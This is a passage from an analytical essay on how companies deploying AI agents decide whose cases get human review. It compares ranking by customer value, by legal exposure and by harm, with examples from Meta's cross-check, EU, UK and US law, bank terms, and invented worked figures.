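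| Let users apply for listing | Declined | No further action |
| Mark listed officials, media and business partners publicly | Declined | No further action |

Meta's clearest improvement was in speed. It cut resolution time by 96% compared with the previous half-year for 90% of the cases that entered the listed accounts' queue in the first half of 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. Meta also had a separate list of accounts that were automatically exempt from particular rules, which it shortened by 55%.

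Meta has made less progress on who gets priority. It first promised to separate out business accounts "wherever possible", but by March 2026 it was again assessing whether this was feasible and was still expanding the programme. It has renamed the first queue Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. Meta argues that the line between business and human rights is often blurred, as it is for a newspaper that also buys advertising. But Meta could move the clearer cases, such as a shoe manufacturer, without settling the difficult ones. Meta also argues that marking accounts publicly would attract hackers and people who want to exploit the delay. The Board had considered those risks and thought that better account security could reduce them.

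Meta has also tried to reduce mistakes for users who aren't on any list. In March 2025 the cross-check team asked the Board how to cover more people, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta then invested more in a system that sends some cases to several reviewers and follows the majority. Unlike the stopping rule for listed accounts, a majority vote doesn't automatically favour the person who posted.

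About one in ten of Meta's removals was still wrong in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The company plans to give more of the work to newer AI models and reserve human reviewers for the most sensitive and difficult cases. If the plan works, there will be fewer mistakes, but whether a person reviews a user's wrongful removal will depend even more on which cases Meta considers sensitive.

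### Advertisers, subscribers and customer scores

Meta tied review to spending more explicitly for advertisers. In 2023 it began sending content from advertisers who spent more than $1,500 a day to human reviewers instead of penalising it automatically, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers*, which summarises a Financial Times report on internal documents. Meta replied that the practice was public knowledge and didn't let the biggest spenders do whatever they wanted, as GRIP's *Meta defends using “guardrails” to protect its high spending advertisers* reports. A human check before a penalty can be consistent with enforcing the rules, but an advertiser who spends $50 a day wouldn't get one and could lose a week's sales to the same false alarm.

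Other leaked documents suggest that advertisers who spent heavily could also get more leniency. Meta blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without a shutdown, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. The two figures come from different documents, and flags and strikes may not be equivalent, so the figures can't be used to calculate a ratio. If the figures are roughly right, money lost by victims of those advertisements helped fund the spending that earned the advertisers this leniency.

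Individuals can subscribe to Meta Verified, which is supposed to include round-the-clock access to a support agent by email or chat. In June 2026 the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld one permanent ban, for violent threats against a journalist, but raised broader concerns about how Meta disables accounts. TechCrunch's *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency* reports that the Board criticised Meta for selling this access and then failing to give banned users "meaningful assistance". Several subscribers told TechCrunch that they hadn't received the support they paid for. One said an agent ended the chat when they mentioned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

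These complaints are anecdotal, so they don't show how many of the bans were wrong or whether subscribers did any better than people who paid nothing. They do illustrate the difference between talking to a person and getting human review, because a support agent who can sympathise but can't reopen a ban isn't a reviewer. A large following doesn't seem to guarantee human review after a ban either. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the users who suspected no human had handled their appeals included some with long-standing, widely followed accounts.

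There is even less evidence outside social media. Software suppliers openly sell faster support at higher prices, and call-centre systems can order callers by how much profit each is expected to bring. A company could use the same score to decide which of an AI agent's customers reach staff. But companies usually keep such scores confidential, and published response times don't show whether customers had mistakes corrected. There seems to be no public record for AI agents comparable to the one for cross-check.

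A standard queueing model gives some idea of how a customer score would affect waiting times. Suppose one employee handles cases that arrive at random and take ten minutes on average. If the employee is busy 90% of the time and takes cases in order of arrival, customers wait 90 minutes on average. If a fifth of customers go to the front of the queue, they wait 11 minutes on average and everyone else waits 110. If the employee is busy 98% of the time, the favoured customers wait 12 minutes and the others wait about ten hours.

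In this model, ordinary customers wait $1/(1-\rho)$ times as long as favoured ones, where $\rho$ is the share of time the employee is busy. Favoured customers hardly notice as the shortage gets worse. Because the company takes their complaints most seriously, ranking by customer value can also hide the need to hire more reviewers.

### The case for putting valuable customers first

One argument for ranking by customer value is that large customers pay for the service everyone uses, including its reviewers. In the earlier example of a telephone company, reviewing the refusal of a credit to a large business account costs $10 and is worth $240 in expected revenue. The remaining $230 would pay for 23 more reviews, but the ranking doesn't require the company to spend it that way. A check on the courier's line is worth only $9.60 to the company, less than the $10 it costs, so the courier still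 gets no review. The argument works when money from large customers pays for additional reviewers. At Meta, the listed accounts instead had priority with regional teams that also served the second queue.

A business customer may have paid for a named contact or a four-hour response, and the deployer should keep that promise. But the promise doesn't reduce what the deployer owes its other customers, so a deployer that sells guaranteed review needs enough staff to provide it without taking reviewers from other people's cases.

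Meta's best argument is that wrongly removing a page or group with a large following can affect millions of people. That is a good reason to review such cases early, but not to rank by revenue, because a volunteer-run page about flood warnings may have far more followers than a heavy advertiser. Meta's algorithm already scored predicted reach separately from the sensitivity of the account.

Reach also makes it worse to leave a harmful post up, because posts from large accounts spread further, as the Neymar case showed. So reach is a reason for a fast decision, not for leaving a flagged post up for five days. The Board suggested hiding the most severe content while reviewers decide. It accepted that Meta could give business partners some extra protection, as long as their cases didn't displace reviews that protect human rights.

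### Where service ends and correction begins

The main objection to ranking by customer value is that a deployer owes a correction to anyone its mistake has wronged. If an agent mishandles a customer's valid $300 claim, the customer has a right to the $300, however much they may spend next year. If they must buy a support plan to get it, they pay twice for the same thing. This objection doesn't depend on a general theory of what money should not buy, because the debt comes from the deployer's own error. It is even stronger for people who aren't customers. Someone an agent wrongly adds to a list of debtors has no customer value, so they would come last in the queue.

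Selling correction also gives the deployer a bad incentive. If wrongly banned users subscribe to reach a person, more wrongful bans bring in more subscriptions. No evidence shows that Meta bans people for this reason, but a company in that position has less to gain from fixing whatever causes the wrongful bans.

A defender of customer ranking could reply that review is a search for mistakes, and that a deployer can owe someone a correction without owing them a search. Since the deployer can't examine every case, it might as well start with its best customers. This argument has some force when the deployer has no reason to suspect any particular decision, but much less when it already has good evidence of error. Reviewers were clearing 70% to 80% of the posts they examined in Meta's second queue, and Meta still let others in the queue time out. A deployer that searches only among valuable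 customers will also rarely discover the corrections it owes to anyone else.

A deployer can reasonably sell service, but it shouldn't sell correction or allocate it by how much customers spend. Service includes a quicker reply, a named contact, a longer explanation, or help with something the deployer didn't get wrong. Correction means finding out whether a decision was wrong and undoing it if it was.

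The distinction is weakest when time matters. A customer who receives a $300 refund on Thursday instead of Tuesday has usually lost little, so the faster refund is a service. But if the courier in the telephone example loses $500 for each working day without a line, a review that takes three days instead of one costs the courier another $1,000, which reconnection doesn't restore. When cases time out unread, the people at the back of the queue get no review at all.

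The timing of the review also matters. Listed accounts on Facebook were reviewed before any penalty, while other users could only appeal afterwards. Even a successful appeal doesn't fully repair the loss. Meta told the Board that most views of a post come while it is fresh, so a user who gets a post back after a week has lost most of its audience.

A deployer also cannot call it service when higher-paying customers get reviewers with more power. If only those reviewers can grant an exception, the same facts lead to different decisions, and the customer has bought a more lenient rule. Paid support is no longer an extra when it is the only way to reach someone who can reopen a case. The decisions under review can do serious harm. Meta's Oversight Board warned that a permanent account ban can cut people off from real-world contacts and damage their mental health and finances, according to Arab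 News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026).

A deployer can test the distinction on its own records. It can take a random sample of similar cases from high-spending and low-spending customers and have reviewers identify the wrong decisions without seeing who the customers are. It can then compare how many of those errors it had corrected in each group, how long the corrections took and what the customers lost while they waited. If only response times differ, and the slower group loses little by waiting, the deployer is selling faster service. When the Board asked Meta whether listed accounts received different penalties from others, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data.

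## Ranking by legal exposure

People with no customer value may still be able to sue, so ranking by legal exposure covers some people whom ranking by customer value leaves out. A deployer can also face a penalty for having no reviewer where the law requires one.

### Where the law requires a person

The EU, the UK and California all require human involvement in some automated decisions. The table shows the position in December 2026.

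| Law | Who is protected | What triggers human review | What the reviewer must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person's request, where a contract or explicit consent permits the automated decision | Change the decision after considering the relevant data | Applies since 2018 |
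| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People affected by high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | Use of the system, not a request | Understand the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users whose posts or accounts a platform restricts, and people who report content | A complaint, for at least six months after the decision | Supervise the answer to the complaint, with suitable qualifications | Applies since February 2024, with small platforms exempt |
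| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person's request | Intervene, and consider the person's objections | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Residents affected by automated decisions on lending, housing, education, work or health care | An appeal, if the business offers one instead of letting people opt out | Interpret the output, weigh it with other information and change the decision | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
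| California SB 947 | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | The employer's reliance on an automated system | Corroborate the system's output | Signed, effective 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 also forbids a solely automated decision unless a contract, a law or the explicit consent of the person affected permits it. Without one of those grounds, a human has to take part before the decision is made, even if no one asks for it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on a contract as the ground even where a human could have made the decision.

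Courts have read Article 22 broadly. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the score. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data. Without an explanation, customers will find it hard to give a reviewer a reason to change the result.

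In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown this involvement to be much more than symbolic.

The AI Act regulates how a deployer supervises a system and doesn't entitle each person to a review. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to the dates in the table.

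Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). The law firm Wiley's alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) says employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss employees. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the result and the employee must receive notice. Employees will also be able to request the data behind the decision. When reliance counts as primary is open to argument, much as Green found with older laws against decisions made "solely" by machines. California's AB 1609 and an EU directive on financial services sold online merely help customers reach a person.

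Much of what customer-service agents do probably falls outside all six. A court may well treat closing a bank account as a significant decision. It is less likely to treat refusing a $300 refund that way, although the Austrian case involved a smaller sum. For decisions outside all six, the deployer mostly faces ordinary claims, such as breach of contract.

### From a claim to a place in the queue

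A deployer can estimate its exposure by multiplying the likelihood of a claim by its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a mistake leads to a claim and $C$ the average cost of a claim, including compensation, fines and lawyers. If $e$ is the agent's chance of error and $k$ the reviewer's catch rate, the value of a review to the deployer is

$$V = e\,k\,p\,C + m.$$

The last term, $m$, is the expected penalty for having no reviewer in a case where the law requires one. The deployer can incur it even if the agent was right, so cases that legally require review can rank first even when errors are rare.

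Claims can also be expensive when the agent made no mistake, so a deployer may ask reviewers to document correct decisions about people who are likely to sue. This leaves reviewers less time to find errors.

Suppose an agent freezes four people's accounts. Each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, a reviewer would correct 60% of the errors, and a mistake would cost each person $2,000. The table uses invented figures for the chance and cost of a legal claim.

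| Affected person | Chance of a claim | Cost of a claim | Exposure | Value of a review to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner with a lawyer | 30% | $12,000 | $3,600 | $108.00 |
| Customer in a country with an active regulator | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $30.00 |
| Customer bound by an arbitration clause | 2% | $6,000 | $120 | $3.60 |
| Outsider who is never told why a payment failed | 0.5% | $12,000 | $60 | $1.80 |

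At $10 a review, the deployer would check only the first two cases. Measured by harm, all four reviews are worth $60.

### Why equal losses produce unequal claims

An arbitration clause commits customers in advance to resolve disputes in a private hearing instead of in court. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) contains such a clause and a waiver of class actions, in which many people pursue one claim together. In a letter, National Consumer Law Center's *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026), consumer groups argue that the waiver in practice prevents redress when many customers each lose a small sum. The clause also limits the internal records a claimant can obtain and sets special procedures for mass arbitration, in which thousands of people file individual claims at once. Customers had 60 days to opt out.

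Suppose a faulty agent costs 10,000 customers $30 each. If they can sue together, there might be a 50% chance of a case that costs the bank $500,000, so its exposure is $250,000. If they have to claim separately, perhaps five will, each case will cost the bank $3,000, and its exposure falls to $15,000. The customers lose $300,000 either way. The letter comes from opponents of arbitration, which can be quicker and cheaper than court for someone with a large individual claim, but few people will go through arbitration or court for $30.

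Small damages have a similar effect even when the law is clearly on the customer's side. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the award was about C$812 including interest and fees, less than many lawyers would charge to review the case. Contracts can also cap damages. In the telephone example, the courier loses $2,500 but the company is liable for only $200, as it might be under a contract that limits compensation to the cost of the service.

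Exposure can also fall overnight while the harm stays the same. Disparate-impact liability disappeared from US federal enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*. This liability covers lending practices that disadvantage a protected group, even without proof of intent. A lender that ranks by federal exposure would have had less reason the next day to review loan refusals caused by such practices, though the applicants lost just as much. Applicants may still have a claim under state law, depending on where they live.

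### The banks' terms for customers' AI agents

In autumn 2026, several US banks set out who is responsible when a customer's own AI agent makes a mistake with their account. The banks don't run these agents, but they decide whether their staff will examine a disputed transaction.

In November Citi (2026) added a section on third-party agents to its online user agreement. Citi cautions customers against using these agents and treats anything an agent does in a customer's account as authorised by the customer. If the customer's login details leak from the agent, Citi also treats what other people do with them as authorised. The customer is responsible for the agent's misunderstandings and for actions beyond its authority, except where the law provides otherwise. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent acted against the customer's instructions, and makes the customer responsible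 for monitoring the agent.

This section exempts tools that Citi provides. The exemption may be reasonable, because Citi can test and control those tools, but it also gives customers a reason to prefer them to a competitor's.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. From 24 November, the bank may treat requests sent through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Customers who give another person access to an account are also responsible for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. An older version of the terms included binding arbitration and a class-action waiver.

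*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that PNC, Citizens, JPMorgan and Bank of America have adopted similar policies and say they won't reverse transactions made by automated assistants. The policies aren't identical. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that the bank thinks a person should approve money leaving an account.

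It is uncertain how far these terms are enforceable. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers and requires banks to investigate reported errors, and customers can't sign those protections away. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login details to the person who made it. Banks are using their terms to try to settle in advance whether that exception covers software that misread an instruction, or a thief who stole the details from the software. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* summarises a Consumer Bankers Association white paper, which warns that the protection may not extend to an agent's errors.

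Banks have good reasons for these terms, since they can't see what a customer told an outside agent, they didn't choose the agent, and sharing a password is risky. But if the terms hold, the customer still loses $2,000 on a mistaken $2,000 transfer, while the bank's legal exposure is close to zero. A bank that ranks disputes by exposure would review such a transfer last.

A company can shift liability to its users and still reduce the harm to them. Under Robinhood's terms, users assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. But Robinhood also keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets users cap their losses with hard spending limits, and provides a button that shuts the agent off.

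### What exposure gets right

Laws on automated decisions cover work, credit, housing and health care, where a mistake can change someone's life. Legislatures chose those areas in public, and people who disagree can campaign to change the laws, as supporters of SB 947 did after the governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. People outside a company can't see or vote on the scores it gives its customers.

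People can also challenge the way a deployer applies the law. The Uber drivers had no purchasing power over Uber, but they could make it explain to a court what its reviewers had done. Fines also give a deployer a financial reason to care about people who bring in no revenue. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This argument supports complying with the law more than ranking by exposure. A deployer that follows the law gives every covered person the review they are entitled to. Ranking by exposure means considering which of those people are likely to enforce that entitlement, a criterion the legislature never agreed to.

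### Reviewers who only sign

The term $m$ creates a second problem because it doesn't depend on the catch rate. If regulators check only that a reviewer existed, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it removes the penalty as effectively as one who catches most errors.

Suppose the expected penalty for having no reviewer is $20 per case and the agent is wrong in 5% of cases. A careful review costs $10 and catches 60% of errors, while signing off without checking costs 50 cents and catches none. Either one avoids the penalty. If the deployer's exposure from a mistake is $500, the careful review saves $25 after its cost and the signature saves $19.50. If an arbitration clause cuts that exposure to $100, the careful review saves only $13, while the signature still saves $19.50. The signature saves more when exposure is below about $317, so a contract that discourages claims can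 make signing off without checking more profitable than careful review.

The person who signs may then take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for it, even if they had little power to prevent it, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

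One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors. Much of the coverage focused more on those errors than on how the automation had left the pilots unprepared to take over.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows a later stage of the same process. An Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian. Its safety operator had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company for how it supervised its operators and for failing to guard against inattention. The operator was at fault, but if the inquiry ends with the person in the crumple zone, the organisation that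 designed the job has little reason to change it.

An employee who has to clear a case every 30 seconds is in a similar position. Deployers can say that a named person approved every decision, but at that pace the person can't have examined the evidence. Citi's terms put customers in much the same position by requiring them to monitor an agent they probably use to avoid watching the account themselves.

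### Laws that bring exposure closer to harm

Economists have a standard remedy for claims that are too rare. If a person loses $H$ and the chance of a successful claim is $p$, an award of

$$D = \frac{H}{p}$$

makes the deployer's expected payment equal to the harm, as Polinsky and Shavell explain in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If one victim in ten wins compensation for a $300 loss, each award would have to be $3,000. Courts rarely know $p$, however, and a fixed award can overshoot. California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 per violation, which encouraged a wave of suits over ordinary website tracking. SB 690, signed in 2026, ends one class of those private suits and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as Frankfurt Kurnit reports. Exposure may have been far above the harm before, and could now fall below it if the attorney general brings few cases.

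Collective claims raise $p$ instead of $D$, so they keep compensation closer to what each person lost. In 2017 the US consumer finance regulator barred financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions, but Congress overturned the rule before it took effect. Cheap tribunals help with individual claims. Moffatt, for example, won against Air Canada in an online tribunal designed for people without lawyers.

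Lawmakers can also decide that a customer's authorisation doesn't end a bank's responsibility. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of scams in which the customer approved the payment, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious transfers. The rule doesn't cover an AI agent's mistake when no scam is involved, but a similar rule could. However, banks that had to pay for errors by agents they can't inspect might block those agents.

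Access to evidence matters most when only the deployer knows what happened. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence about its software, and to presume a defect if it refuses. But the directive mainly covers manufacturers, and it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly refused loan. A similar presumption for deployers could let a court treat a decision as unreviewed if the company can't show how long a reviewer spent on the case and what they saw.

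A law could deal with signatures given without real review by tying the penalty $m$ to the catch rate. A deployer would satisfy the duty only if its reviewers caught a minimum share of planted errors. If they fell short, the deployer would be liable, not the reviewers. Deployers would then have a reason to give reviewers enough time.

The remedies that rely on claims can't help someone who never learns that an agent rejected their job application. For that person $p$ is zero, and no award is large enough to make up for it. A regulator would have to examine a random sample of the deployer's decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

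## Ranking by the harm at stake

A job applicant who never learns that an agent rejected them brings the deployer no revenue and poses no legal risk, but may have lost a year's wages. Ranking by harm includes that loss. It also gives two people who stand to lose the same thing the same priority, even if only one of them has a lawyer or a large account. This is difficult because the deployer has to estimate other people's losses, which don't appear in its own financial records.

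### What goes into a harm score

A harm score usually starts with severity, meaning how much a person loses if the error stands. Financial losses are easy to score, but a lost home or a missed course of treatment needs either a monetary value or a rating on a scale.

Reversibility matters because a late correction can't undo every loss. If an agent freezes a tenant's wages and the tenant loses their flat, releasing the wages a month later doesn't bring the flat back.

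A trivial error can become serious when it affects many people, and an agent that changes a price or writes to a whole mailing list can affect thousands at once. The score should also reflect how well each person can absorb the loss. Losing $1,500 would annoy someone with savings but could cause someone without them to miss a month's rent. Few schemes measure this directly, probably because doing so requires information about people's finances.

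### Sorting systems and actions into tiers

Canada's federal government has graded automated decisions by their likely effects since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a questionnaire about each system before using it, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada. The table gives the current scoring bands and the human role that the directive's 2023 version requires.

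| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | None required in each decision |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | None required in each decision |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

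Draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept this division. They added that people should take part in quality assurance at the two lower levels and be able to override the system.

The directive ranks whole systems, not individual cases. A person has to decide every case in a Level III system, so a department can't ration review within it or lawfully take on more cases than its staff can decide. A Level II system doesn't require a reviewer for any particular decision, even when the occasional applicant stands to lose a great deal.

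The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up points across all its risk questions, so low-risk data can offset a high score for harm. It has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them concern the decision's impact, including its reversibility and duration, and carry 52 points. Sixteen concern the data and carry 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero for everything else would reach 31% of the total, which is Level II, and could decide without a person. No real system would score like that, since a decision with grave effects nearly always uses personal data, but the same offset can still lower a real system's score.

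Good safeguards also lower the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the points on 41 further questions, about things like audit trails and consultation, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A system at 56% would drop to 48%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That makes sense if the safeguards catch errors as well as a person would, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they do.

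Schemes for AI agents grade individual actions instead. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends three tiers. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking any that are high-risk or irreversible. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a "safe default". The deployer has to decide whom that default should protect, because leaving a suspicious account frozen protects the bank but harms a customer who can't reach their wages.

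In their 2026 framework for multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People review an action if it is high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or if the system has low confidence in it. Any one of these is enough, so an irreversible action gets reviewed even if the data behind it is harmless. But an agent that deals with the public takes external actions all day, and the rule, read literally, would send nearly all of them to a person. Reid and colleagues therefore also set a maximum load per reviewer for each tier. If the top tier still holds more cases than reviewers can check, the deployer needs a finer way to rank the cases within it.

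### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts have weighed the same considerations for fifty years, using a test the Supreme Court set in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, after obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, a state agency wrote to him that his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. His benefits stopped anyway. He could ask the agency to reconsider and then request a hearing, but he would receive no payments during that process, which took more than a year. He sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

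The Court held that the procedure due to a person depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

These are close to the terms in the earlier rule that a review is worth doing when its value exceeds its cost, though the Court didn't multiply them, and the government's interest can include more than cost. The Court weighed the loss to the affected person, not the loss to the agency. Due process binds governments, so a private company's refund agent doesn't have to pass this test, but the company can still choose to use it.

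Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because a mistake could deprive someone of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court now reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, and that a worker who wins later receives back pay. It also thought a hearing would add little, since most cases depend on written medical reports. It warned that the cost of protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

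The Court's reasoning shows how a harm score can go wrong. The Court assessed the typical recipient because it held that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan's dissent noted that the lender had reportedly foreclosed on Eldridge's home, the family had lost its furniture, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not undo the foreclosure. The averages also overstated what a typical family had. Disabled workers' families had mean liquid assets of $4,862 in 1965, but the median was $940.

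Estimating the chance of error was no easier. The parties proposed reversal rates as high as 58.6% of appeals that reached a hearing and as low as 3.3% of all denials, counting only reversals at the hearing stage or later. Including earlier reconsiderations raised the second rate to 12.2%. Using the highest rate instead of the lowest would make the estimated value of a hearing almost eighteen times as high. None of these rates includes people the agency wronged who never appealed, which is another reason to measure errors with a random audit.

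### Four cases and 200 reviews

The figures in this example are invented. A bank's agent handles 800 cases a day, 200 of each of four types, and the bank's staff can review 200 of the 800. Reviewers correct half of the errors they see.

| Case type | Chance of error | Revenue at risk | Liability | Personal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a business disputes a fee | 2% | $5,000 | $500 | $300 |
| B: a customer requests their data, with statutory penalties for mistakes | 2% | $20 | $5,000 | $50 |
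| C: the agent freezes an account that receives wages | 5% | $40 | $100 | $1,500 |
| D: a wealthy customer tries to reverse a card payment (a chargeback) | 5% | $400 | $100 | $2,000 |

Multiplying the chance of error by the 50% catch rate and by each loss gives the value of one review.

| Case type | Counting revenue | Counting liability | Counting personal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
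| B | $0.20 | $50.00 | $0.50 |
| C | $1.00 | $2.50 | $37.50 |
| D | $10.00 | $2.50 | $50.00 |

If the bank ranks by revenue, all 200 reviews go to A. If it ranks by liability, they all go to B, and if it ranks by personal loss, they all go to D. Real rankings would be less lopsided, because the chance of error varies from case to case within each type.

Ranking by personal loss prevents $10,000 of customers' losses a day, compared with $600 when ranking by revenue and $100 when ranking by liability. But the wealthy customers still get the reviews. People with more money tend to have more of it at stake, so ranking by harm in plain dollars can give nearly the same order as ranking by customer value.

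A welfare weight corrects for this by counting a given loss for more when it falls on a poorer person. A common form is

$$w = \left(\frac{y_0}{y}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $y$ is the person's income, $y_0$ is a reference income, and the exponent $\eta$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. With an exponent of 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. With an exponent of 1.3, it is worth about two and a half times as much.

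If C's customers have a third of the income of D's, and D's income is the reference, an exponent of 1.3 gives C a weight of $3^{1.3}$, or about 4.2. A review of a C case is then worth about $156, against $50 for a D case, so C gets all 200 reviews. A and B would need very large weights to match C's value per review.

The exponent of 1.3 appears in the Green Book (2022), the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending. It is close to the 1.26 that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008) by comparing people's incomes with their reported happiness in more than 50 countries. That method assumes rich and poor people use a happiness scale in much the same way. The choice of exponent is also partly political. The US budget office recommended 1.4 to federal agencies in 2023, and the Trump administration revoked the guidance in 2025.

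In this example, C ranks above D at any exponent above about 0.26, so a bank could reject the Green Book's figure of 1.3 as much too high and still reach the same ranking. At 1.3, C ranks above D as long as its customers earn less than about 80% of what D's customers earn.

The simple weight actually understates the difference when a loss takes a large part of someone's income, because each further dollar hurts more than the one before. For an exponent above 1, the full loss of welfare from losing $L$ dollars is

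$$\frac{(y-L)^{1-\eta}-y^{1-\eta}}{\eta-1}.$$

If C's customers earn $2,000 a month and D's earn $6,000, the simple weight makes an error in C about three times as bad as one in D. The full formula makes it about five and a half times as bad. This assumes that the whole loss falls in one month and that nobody can borrow or draw on savings.

Like the courier's phone line, the frozen wage accounts (C) would go unreviewed even if the bank could hire more staff. At $10 a review, checking all 200 cases of one type costs $2,000 a day, but checking C would save the bank only $700 in revenue and liability. Checking D would save $2,500, and checking A or B would save at least $10,000 each. The harm ranking therefore matters most for C, because the bank has no financial reason to review it.

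### Losses the deployer can't see

A bank knows how much it earns from a customer's account, but not whether the customer's rent is due on Friday. AI agents add to the uncertainty because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a conventional risk assessment lists everything a system might do, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Records of past failures don't help much, because public databases mainly hold incidents that became news and organisations tend not to disclose the subtler failures they find internally.

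On Canada's questionnaire, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a system whose effects nobody has studied can look safer than one with known faults. It would be better to give unknown answers a high provisional score. This would fill the review queue for a while, but it would give the department a reason to find the answers.

A ranking only has to put cases in roughly the right order, so the objection is weaker than it seems. In the invented example, the bank could overestimate the loss in C threefold and C would still come first. The other bases for ranking also depend on guesses. Customer value depends on what someone will spend in future, and legal exposure depends on whether they will sue. Companies have had more practice at these estimates, which may be why they seem more reliable.

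A deployer can also ask customers about the harm they face, for example by including a question in an account-freeze notice about whether they need the money for rent or medicine that week. Some people will exaggerate, but a false answer wastes a $10 review, while ignoring a true one could lead to someone losing their home. Deployers also need to update their estimates of harm. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to reassess regularly where human review is most beneficial, according to its *Human review*.

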